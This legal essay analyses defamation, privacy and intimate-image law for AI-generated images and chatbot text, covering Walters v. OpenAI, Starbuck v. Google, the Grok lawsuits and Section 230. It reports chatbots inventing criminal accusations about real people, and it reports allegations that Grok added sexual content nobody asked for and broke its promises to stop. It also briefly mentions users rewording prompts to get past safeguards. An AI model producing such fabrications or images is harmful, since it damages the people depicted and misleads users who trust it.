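Defamation is easy to confuse with other claims, such as violation of the right of publicity. That claim doesn't require a falsehood or damage to reputation, so a basketball star can sue over an advertisement that flatters him.

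False light, which many but not all American states recognize, covers false impressions that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, whether or not they damage a reputation. In *Solano v. Playgirl* (2002), a magazine put a genuine photograph of a shirtless television actor on its cover, surrounded by suggestive headlines. A federal appeals court let him sue because readers might think he appeared nude inside.

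Malicious falsehood is an English legal claim for false statements that cause financial loss, and the claimant has to prove malice. In 1990, two journalists got into the hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye and photographed and interviewed him. According to a case summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the court held that an article implying that he had given informed consent would be a malicious falsehood. His likely loss was the chance to sell his own story.

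### The elements of a claim

For a picture, a defamation claim has up to six elements:

1. The picture makes a factual claim that viewers could take seriously.
2. Viewers would understand that the claim is about the claimant.
3. The defendant communicated it to at least one person besides the claimant.
4. The claim would make reasonable people think less of the claimant.
5. The claim is false.
6. The defendant was at fault, for instance because they knew it was false.

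Countries disagree about who has to prove falsity, and several don't require fault at all.

A picture can defame someone who isn't in it. In *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929), an English newspaper published a photograph of a man and a woman with a caption announcing their engagement. The man was already married, and his wife won damages because people who knew her might conclude that she had been living with him unmarried. The newspaper had printed what the man told it, but its good faith was no defense.

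### How a picture can state a fact

England's Defamation Act 2013 defines "statement" to include pictures and visual images, but courts had accepted the idea long before. In 1893, Alfred Monson stood trial for murder in Scotland, and the jury found the case "not proven". Madame Tussauds in London then exhibited a wax figure of him with a gun, close to its Chamber of Horrors, which displayed notorious murderers. The figure had his name on it but no accusation. The judges in *Monson v Tussauds* (1894) agreed that exhibiting it there could be libel, although a jury later awarded him only a farthing, a quarter of a penny.

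The arrest picture looks like a photograph, so viewers assume a camera recorded the scene, and they infer from the police officers that the prime minister is suspected of a crime. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. An arrest picture without words probably conveys reasonable grounds for suspicion. Adding the caption "Prime minister took bribes" would make it an accusation of guilt. The caption "A scene from our new television drama" would remove the accusation.

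*Charleston v News Group* (1995) is the leading English case on pictures and their accompanying text. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The makers of a pornographic computer game had put their faces on the bodies of models who seemed to be having sex. The *News of the World* printed the pictures under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?", and the article explained that the actors were unwitting victims.

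The actors admitted that the article as a whole did not defame them, but argued that many people would have looked only at the headline and pictures and concluded that the actors had agreed to take part. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument. *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* (Tan, 1995) explains that English law gives a publication a single meaning, the one that an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it. Someone who reads only the headline doesn't count as that reader. Judges call reading the publication as a whole "taking the bane and the antidote together".

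The antidote has to be easy to find, though. The case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* quotes Lord Nicholls's warning that newspapers with defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader might miss a correction further down. The Independent reported at the time that the Court of Appeal had made a similar point about disclaimers in less obvious places.

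In American law, a misleading front page can be defamatory even if the article inside corrects it. In *Kaelin v. Globe* (1998), a tabloid's front page carried the headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" about Kato Kaelin, a witness in the O. J. Simpson murder case. The article, on page 17, explained that "it" meant perjury. A federal appeals court held that a jury could still find the front page defamatory.

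Social media users are even less likely than newspaper readers to read to the end. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), the UK Supreme Court said that people scroll through Facebook quickly and form an impression without much analysis. If the user who posts the arrest picture writes "made with AI" at the end of a long caption that the app cuts off, a court that follows *Stocker* should give the label little weight. A large label across the picture would correct the false impression much more effectively, and it would stay with the image when someone copies it without the caption.

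### Fault and proof in five countries

The main American rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had run a civil rights advertisement containing several factual errors, and a city commissioner in Alabama won $500,000 over it. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that public officials must prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any ill will. In a later case, the Court explained that recklessness means having serious doubts about the truth and publishing anyway.

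The Court later extended the actual malice rule to public figures. *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) established that they can't avoid the rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of defamation. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence to recover for actual harm.

| | Who proves truth or falsity | Fault | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The claimant, at least on matters of public concern | Actual malice for public figures; usually negligence for others | Courts presume it in some cases |
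| England | The defendant proves truth | Not required, but a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest is a defense | Serious harm, actual or likely |
| Germany | Usually the defendant proves truth | Not required for an order to stop; required for damages | Compensation for injured feelings only in serious cases |
| Australia | The defendant proves truth | Not required, but there are defenses for responsible publication | Serious harm, in most states since 2021 |
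| China | Usually the claimant | Required; negligence is enough | Damage to reputation |

A senior politician who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove what the publisher was thinking, which isn't required in England. But English claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. The Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual or likely effect, not just on how bad it sounds. A claim over a convincing fake may therefore fail if only three people saw it.

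Under an exception in German law, the claimant may have to prove that a story is false if the newspaper properly researched a matter of public interest. Someone who generated the arrest picture has done no such research, so the exception would not apply to them.

### When software composes the statement

Fault rules assume that somebody knew, or should have known, what a statement said. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, usually no employee sees it before the user does. Courts have begun to deal with this problem in lawsuits over generated text.

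In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and never published it, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled against him without a trial, for three separate reasons:

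- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.
- OpenAI was not at fault. Walters, whom the court considered a public figure, had not shown even negligence, let alone actual malice.
- Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

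Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make false statements. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reply that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would be liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. The court also relied on OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Walters did not try to rebut the expert.

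Goldman, a law professor, has little sympathy for Walters but objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard, because it more or less sets the industry's practice. The decision is also a weak precedent, because better evidence could have changed the court's view of negligence, and almost any other claimant would have had some damages.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck may have a better case against Google. He lists 22 false statements that its AI products allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and a nonexistent criminal conviction. Google's legal department had received two written complaints from him before the first of these statements. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit.

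In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explains that a public figure suing an organization must prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that would normally be a reporter or an editor, but for a chatbot it might be the engineers who designed it or the staff who received a complaint and did nothing. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams left that question for later because creating and managing such a product is a team effort.

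She also allowed some doubtful evidence. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people like him. Google objected that he was calling the AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe these statements. The objection is good because a chatbot can invent facts about its own records or design as easily as it can invent a conviction. But a Delaware judge at this stage asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Surviving such a motion doesn't mean much, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* points out that Walters's suit survived one too.

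Other cases are no further along, or ended without a ruling on defamation:

- James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He says that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The software may have confused him with the killer in his own story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and that Keene filed a new complaint in October alleging that the errors had continued.
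- Starbuck also sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025.
- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact helped expose the bribery. He later dropped the matter.

A Munich court has gone further than the American courts by holding Google responsible for AI Overviews that falsely connected two publishers with fraudulent schemes (ASIS International, 2026). Google had not corrected the statements after a warning letter, and the court rejected its argument that the content wasn't its own. Google has objected to the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In Germany, claimants who only want a statement stopped don't have to prove fault, so they don't have to show who at the company knew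 what.

All these disputes concern text, and no court seems to have decided a defamation claim over a still picture from an image generator. The closest decision is probably one from Beijing in March 2026, about AI-generated videos. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), a user falsely claimed in the videos that a deceased livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work 15-hour days. The host's agency sued over its own reputation. The court ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation, because people must check AI-generated material before they publish it, and this user had neither cited sources nor labeled the videos. The accusations could have been just as damaging in writing, so the case offers little guidance on what factual claims a picture alone can convey.

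The text cases also differ from the arrest picture in who invents the falsehood. Riehl wanted the truth, and ChatGPT supplied a falsehood that nobody had asked for. The user who requests the arrest picture makes up the arrest and has the software illustrate it. That user knows the picture is false, so most of the difficulty in Walters disappears, at least in a claim against the user. The wrong face is more like Walters, since the user asks for a real councillor and the software introduces the falsehood.

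### Whether a warning defeats the claim

AI companies routinely warn users that their products make mistakes. In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that because of such warnings ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). The argument has three premises:

1. The people who saw the false statement also saw the warning.
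2. A reasonable person who has seen the warning would not take the statement as fact.
3. A statement that no reasonable person would take as fact is not defamatory.

The third premise is sound, and it protects jokes and fantasies as well as chatbots. But the test is what a reasonable reader would think. The Georgia court also gave weight to the fact that Riehl himself did not believe ChatGPT, though Adams notes that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement.

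The second premise is much weaker. Readers can't tell from a general warning which statements are false. In its terms, as quoted by AEI, OpenAI tells users not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth", which still suggests that it is a source. A newspaper could not print accusations freely by warning on every page that some of its stories may be wrong. Riehl had much more specific reasons for doubt, including the date of the lawsuit. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that they disregard its output.

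The first premise depends on evidence. Adams would not yet consider Google's warnings because nothing in the record showed their wording or who had seen them. With pictures, this premise usually fails as soon as someone shares the result, because the warning stays in the chat window. People who see the arrest picture on a social network get only the picture and whatever the user wrote about it.

Warnings can also count as evidence of care, as they did in Walters, and care matters to fault. They are weaker evidence once a company has received a specific complaint. If Google's staff knew that Starbuck had no criminal conviction and could have stopped the product from inventing one, a general notice about mistakes would not change what they knew. Starbuck may not be able to prove those facts.

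Viewers of the arrest picture need a visible label, on the picture or in the post, to know that the arrest never happened. "AI can make mistakes" is the wrong warning here because the generator correctly drew what the user requested.

### The arrest picture

The user who posts the arrest picture as news has probably defamed the prime minister in all five countries. Viewers can recognize the prime minister and will believe the arrest happened, and an arrest suggests a crime. The user made the picture and so knew it was false, which satisfies even the actual malice standard. An American court would require clear and convincing evidence of that knowledge, but the prompt should be enough if the claimant can get it from the operator.

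In England, the uncertain element is serious harm. A prime minister can appear on television within the hour, and news organizations will quickly report that the picture is fake. Lasting damage is therefore less likely than for the councillor, whose denial few people would hear. But if the picture spread widely the night before an election, it could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

Someone who shares the picture, unlike the person who made it, may honestly believe it is real. If so, they lack actual malice and would probably not be liable in the United States, even if they were careless. In England or Australia, they could be liable without any fault unless a defense applied.

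The White House altered a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong to make her appear to sob. That picture would be harder to challenge as defamation, because her arrest was real, so the most damaging suggestion was true, and few people would think less of someone for crying. A false light claim would fit better, but Minnesota, where she was arrested, is one of the states that reject such claims.

### The wrong face

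The website that publishes the invented portrait makes a false statement about the councillor, whom the caption identifies. Publishing it is also careless, since the councillor's real photograph is probably on the council's website. But a defamation claim would normally fail, because being shown with somebody else's pleasant, ordinary face wouldn't make reasonable people think less of the councillor.

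In *Berkoff v Burchill* (1996), the English Court of Appeal held by two to one that calling an actor "hideously ugly" could be defamatory if it made him an object of ridicule. A generated picture might be defamatory if it gave someone a grotesque face or made them look drunk at a council meeting. AlgorithmWatch found that generators produce faces with the wrong apparent ethnicity from names alone. These pictures should not be defamatory on that basis, because reasonable people don't think less of someone for their ethnicity.

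The invented face may also happen to match a stranger's. If the website puts it above an article accusing the councillor of taking bribes, the stranger's friends might think the article is about the stranger. An English judge considered a similar problem in *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), in which a woman closely resembled a model in a newspaper advertisement for a pornographic website. He accepted that people who knew her could think she was the model, but he dismissed her claim because publishers can't reasonably check every picture for lookalikes. The same reasoning should protect the website from the stranger's claim, although the website's case is a little weaker because it could have avoided the risk by using a real photograph of the councillor.

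After Grok invented a face for the immigration agent in Minneapolis, some men were targeted. If they sued, their claim would rest mainly on the accusation that a man with their name had killed someone, and it would be almost as strong without the picture.

### Why the sexualized picture usually falls under other laws

The singer could sue for defamation if viewers would believe that she had really posed. But her complaint doesn't depend on anyone believing it. If the publisher clearly labels the picture as fake, or posts it on a site where everything is fake, it still humiliates her but no longer makes a false claim about her. The *Neighbours* actors lost for roughly that reason. She would also have to argue that people would think less of a woman for posing sexually, which she may not believe herself.

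Laws on intimate images focus on consent rather than on whether a picture is defamatory. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime, with some conditions, to knowingly publish a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. It also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. England has made it an offense to share intimate pictures of adults, real or fake, without their consent, and more recently to create the fakes.

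These laws generally require nudity, a sexual act or something close to it. If the picture shows the singer fully dressed in a suggestive pose, she may have to rely instead on publicity rights, personality rights, false light or defamation.

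## Who is responsible: user, operator, developer or platform

Someone who posts the arrest picture as news or publishes the sexualized picture has usually broken the law. But users can be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, and suing one doesn't stop the others. So people depicted this way have begun to sue the companies whose software made the pictures. Courts have decided little so far about whether those companies are liable.

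### Four grounds of responsibility

A party can be responsible for a harmful picture because:

1. it chose the content, meaning what the picture would show or how to present it;
2. it supplied the likeness, by training a model that can draw the person, making an add-on or uploading a photograph;
3. it could have prevented the harm cheaply;
4. it knew about the harm or had good reason to expect it.

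Supplying the likeness is, on its own, a weak reason to hold someone responsible for a generated image. A news photographer's portrait of the prime minister may end up in a training dataset, but nobody would blame the photographer for a generated picture of the prime minister being arrested.

American judges often assess the cost of prevention with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

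B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a check costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a 10% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so skipping the check would be careless. For an image generator, B also includes the lawful pictures that a check would block, so the burden of a filter can be small for one kind of picture and large for another.

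Every operator knows that some users will request sexual pictures of celebrities. This general knowledge is a reason to take precautions, even if the operator doesn't know that a particular account is making such pictures of a particular singer. When someone complains about a specific picture or account, the operator also has a reason to act on it.

Several parties can be responsible for the same picture, and one party's guilt doesn't necessarily reduce another's.

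### The argument that only the user is responsible

The argument for blaming only the user has five steps:

1. A picture harms someone because of what it shows and how its publisher presents it.
2. The user decides both, since the model draws nothing until someone asks.
3. People who supply a general-purpose tool are not responsible for what another adult freely does with it.
4. An image generator is a general-purpose tool.
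5. Therefore, only the user is responsible.

The argument that the user is responsible is fairly convincing for the arrest picture, because the user made up the arrest and lied about it in the caption. It is even more convincing if the user spent an hour rewording the request to get around the operator's safeguards.

Users sometimes decide less than the argument assumes, because a short prompt leaves most of the picture to the system. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI alleges that a reporter asked Grok for images of Taylor Swift, without asking it to undress her, and received topless videos. If that is true, the software added the harmful part. Similarly, the user who wanted the councillor's portrait didn't choose the wrong face.

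The claim about tools is also too broad. In many American states, a bar that keeps serving an obviously drunk customer can be liable if the customer then causes a crash, even though the customer chose to drink and drive. The bartender could see the danger and could have stopped serving.

An operator can refuse any request, much as a bartender can refuse to serve a customer, because it runs the model on its own computers and receives every request. A pencil manufacturer loses that kind of control when it sells its pencils. OpenAI and other operators already use software to check requests and pictures, so expecting those checks to cover obvious abuse adds little intrusion, even though few customers would want a copy shop to look at every page.

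### The argument that the operator shares responsibility

The opposing argument doesn't deny that the user is to blame:

1. The operator's system turns the user's request into a picture.
2. The operator knows that some users will request harmful pictures of real people.
3. It can prevent many of those pictures cheaply.
4. Someone who contributes to a harm that they expect and could cheaply prevent shares responsibility for it, even if another person intended it.
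5. Therefore, the operator shares responsibility for those pictures.

Most of the disagreement over developers' responsibility is about how hard it is to block harmful pictures and how many legitimate uses would be lost. For pictures that undress real people, the evidence favors holding developers responsible. Competing services refused the requests that Grok accepted in Reuters' test, and the share of pictures of people in minimal clothing on Grok's public account fell sharply within weeks, so xAI could probably have prevented many of these pictures sooner. Few lawful pictures require undressing someone who hasn't agreed, although a filter may inconvenience people who want to edit pictures of themselves.

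The advertisement is different because the operator can't tell whether the star agreed to it. To prevent unauthorized advertisements, the operator would have to refuse most pictures of athletes with products.

An operator that knows some users will make harmful pictures should take sensible precautions, but it shouldn't be liable for every picture that gets past them. Critics could object that such general knowledge isn't enough to make a company responsible, since carmakers also know that some drivers will kill people. Society still expects carmakers to install brakes and seat belts, but not to prevent every crash.

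This limit matters because if operators had to pay for every harmful picture but never for a wrongful refusal, their safest business decision would be to refuse nearly every request about a real person, including the cartoon. That is a good reason to make liability depend on carelessness, but not to exempt operators altogether.

### Section 230 and who made the picture

In the United States, a company may escape liability even if it deserves some blame. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Reason gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the person who wrote it is responsible, not Meta.

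The protection has three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

The third condition is the difficult one for image generators. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A user and a company can therefore both be providers of the same picture, and the statute does not protect the company for what it helped create.

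Courts had to decide how much a website can contribute to unlawful content before it loses protection under Section 230. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding roommates required people to answer questions that allegedly led to illegal discrimination. According to Villanueva's *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, denied protection because the site had materially contributed to the alleged illegality. The site kept its protection for an open-ended "Additional Comments" box, which didn't encourage users to write anything unlawful.

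A company is responsible only if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a typo in a defamatory post would not make it responsible, but adding a false accusation would.

If a user makes a sexualized picture of a singer with another company's software and posts it on X, X has a strong Section 230 defense because the user provided the picture. If the user instead asks Grok to undress the singer, the operator has probably contributed to what makes the picture unlawful, because the user provided only a request and Grok generated the intimate image.

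An operator could compare its prompt box to the comments box on Roommates.com, since both accept anything. But the comments box displayed what users typed, while an image generator turns a few words into a realistic scene. The comparison fits the arrest picture better, because the user supplied the false claim and the system illustrated it, though the system still added the realism that makes people believe the claim.

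Operators might also argue that a model only remixes other people's material. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this defense should fail if the false information didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words people have already encountered. The same reasoning fits generated pictures well, because the generator produces a scene that no camera recorded.

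No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects an operator from a claim over a generated likeness. The closest rulings came in March 2026, when one federal judge in California decided two cases about investment scams on Facebook on the same day. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares them:

- In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the fraudulent advertisements. The judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He accepted that the tools needed the scammers' input, but held that the resulting language was still Meta's creation.
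- In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge dismissed the case under Section 230, because the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses in false endorsements.

These rulings would protect a platform that only displayed and promoted the basketball star's advertisement, but perhaps not one whose software drew the star. Bouck is a weak precedent because the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case for another reason. The investors' claim that Meta had created the false statements helped them avoid Section 230, but it also made their case a securities dispute, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

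The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes a trend of courts hesitating to protect companies whose AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content, at least early in a case. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, says it doesn't cover chatbots such as Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. Courts may consider his view but needn't follow it, because Congress voted on the law's text, not on his later interpretation of it.

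Courts may take years to give an authoritative answer on who is responsible. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *CA v. Meta* that Meta had no right to immediately appeal a lower court's denial of Section 230 protection. Companies sued in that circuit will often have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal such a denial, and many lawsuits settle first.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, and appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state publicity rights. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does, while the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal law. The basketball star might therefore be able to sue a platform over the advertisement in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles.

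### The lawsuits over Grok

Most of the lawsuits that test an operator's responsibility concern Grok, which is made by xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence). The plaintiffs' accusations are serious, but the rulings so far have mostly been about procedure.

| Case | Main legal theories | Rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | Defective product | The case should move to Texas |
| Class action from January 2026 | Defective design, negligence, likeness rights, defamation and others | No pause and no move to Texas |
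| People depicted as children | Harm from the companies' AI tools | None reported on liability |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection | None yet; filed in November 2026 |
| Jess Asato, in London | Privacy and data protection | None reported; the company filed its defense in October 2026 |

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok turned real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, into sexual images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) reports that she also alleges Grok promised to stop but then made many more. Her complaints to the company would be good evidence that it had specific knowledge. Grok's promise would be weaker evidence, because a chatbot can generate a promise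 without any employee seeing it.

Her case treats Grok as a defective product. Under the New York test that Baldocchi describes, she must show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its risks, which is close to asking whether xAI could have prevented the harm cheaply. This theory may also avoid Section 230 because it concerns the company's design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim that a Snapchat feature displaying users' speed had encouraged reckless driving. But American courts disagree about whether software is a "product".

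So far, St. Clair and xAI have mainly disputed where their case should be heard. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying" (Curley, 2026, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*). In June, a New York federal judge sided with xAI on the location. In July, the court refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, 2026, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

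The January class action began with a South Carolina woman who says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had published a bikini version. The image stayed up for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three more people have since joined the suit.

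In its complaint, the law firm Berger Montague lists precautions it considers standard in the industry: removing sexual material from training data, hiring testers to attack the safeguards, filtering prompts, giving the model protective instructions and checking finished pictures. The firm alleges that xAI omitted them or used them inadequately. It also quotes instructions xAI published for Grok, which gave the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed some.

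The lawyers overstate their case when they claim that several of these measures would each have prevented all the pictures. OpenAI's tests show that determined users sometimes get past several checks, and a model trained without nude images can still generate a picture of someone in a bikini. The plaintiffs only need to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the pictures of them.

xAI asked the court to move the class action to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). In September, the judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. The plaintiffs can therefore continue in California, but they haven't yet proved anything about xAI's safeguards.

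Another suit could establish more about developers' responsibility. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). Police had arrested one person who used Grok in this way (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *Doe v X.AI Corp*). By July, the case had new plaintiffs and named Stability AI as a defendant too (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). If the claims against Stability AI concern an open-weight model that other people downloaded and ran, the court will have to consider what duty a developer has to people harmed by images it never processed.

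A separate class action filed in August accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This accusation is also unproven. If it were true, xAI would bear some responsibility for later images too, because the training would have helped Grok make them.

Virginia and Oregon instead accuse SpaceX of violating state consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). They allege that the company misled people about Grok's safety while promoting its "spicy" mode without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Section 230 should matter less to this claim because it concerns the company's own promises about its product, not information provided by someone else.

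### Asato's suit and the company's own suit against a user

Britain has no equivalent of Section 230, so a case there has to address the company's role more directly. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing SpaceXSI over sexualized images of her that users made with Grok. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) summarizes the company's two main defenses. SpaceXSI argues that the images it left online could not breach her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognize them as fictitious. The company also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts.

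The argument about fiction would be much stronger in a defamation case, since an obvious fake can still humiliate someone. The argument about prompts is true, but it covers only who chose the content. Asato replies that the company built the model, added graphic details to requests, gathered images from the internet and published the results from its own account. If she proves this, the company helped choose the content and supply the likeness, and it also published the results.

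She wants an order requiring permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. To catch uploaded photographs of her, the company would probably need to recognize her face, which means processing more of her personal data.

xAI agrees that someone should pay in at least some cases. In July 2026, it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Techdirt pointed out the irony in its headline, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The suit is reasonable in itself, since the user is the most obvious wrongdoer if the accusation is true. But proving that he was responsible would not prove that xAI wasn't.

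### Terms of service

Operators also use contracts to shift responsibility to users. Their terms of service can forbid harmful requests, specify which court hears disputes and require users to cover the operator's losses if a third party sues. A ban on harmful requests helps justify suspending an account, but it prevents little unless the operator enforces it.

Even enforceable terms bind only people who agreed to them. xAI says that three of the four plaintiffs in the January class action clicked a "Got it" button on notices about X's updated terms and kept using their accounts. The fourth alleges that her father altered childhood pictures of her, and there is no allegation that she uses X. The singer in the sexualized picture may also never have used the service that made it.

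Courts don't always enforce the terms against users either. In August 2026, a federal judge in a Grok user's separate privacy lawsuit found that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen displayed the terms conspicuously enough. The notice was in small gray text at the bottom of a black page, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). St. Clair's case differed because she conceded that she had seen the terms.

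### Minnesota's ban and the federal removal duty

Minnesota passed a new law banning apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualized images. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 such images could cost a company $50 billion.

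xAI sued to overturn the law in July. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it just before it took effect, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the state enacted it. On September 4, he refused again, on the grounds that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. His stated reasons don't settle whether the law violates the First Amendment. The federal Justice Department supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

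The law assigns responsibility to the party that can refuse the request, which makes sense for apps that exist to undress people. Its weakness is that, by xAI's account, it imposes strict liability with no exemption for careful companies. Suppose an operator receives a million forbidden requests and blocks 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 pictures could still cost it $500 million:

1,000 × $500,000 = $500,000,000

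Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law could cover even people who edit pictures of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the law but thinks the final version fails to balance free speech with remedies for the people depicted.

The federal Take It Down Act concentrates on publication instead. People who violate its ban on publishing intimate fakes of adults can face up to two years in prison. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to follow this procedure:

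1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states in good faith that they did not consent to it.
2. The platform removes the picture within 48 hours.
3. It makes reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission can penalize platforms that don't comply, but, as Baldocchi points out, the act gives victims no right to sue for damages. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people who knowingly make or distribute such fakes.

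The removal duty applies no matter who made the picture, and the victim's request gives the platform specific knowledge of it. But the duty does little about generators. A user can make a slightly different picture in seconds, and the platform has no duty under the act to search for it until someone complains again. The duty applies mainly to services that provide a forum for users' content, so a generator that returns pictures privately may not be covered. X is covered, whether a picture came from Grok or elsewhere.

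### Europe and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting companies from liability for illegal content, but only if they don't know about it or remove it promptly once they do. Like Section 230, this protection concerns material users provide, so it is doubtful whether it covers a picture that the company's own software generated and posted.

The largest platforms, including X, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the design of their services. These can include a feature that lets strangers generate undressed images of people in replies, even before anyone complains about a particular picture. Villanueva notes that the law does not make clear when a risk becomes systemic or how to measure it. In January 2026, the European Commission extended its existing proceedings against X to cover Grok.

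In March, the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from generating non-consensual nude images and set daily fines, PPC Land reports. The order applied to generating the images, not just hosting them.

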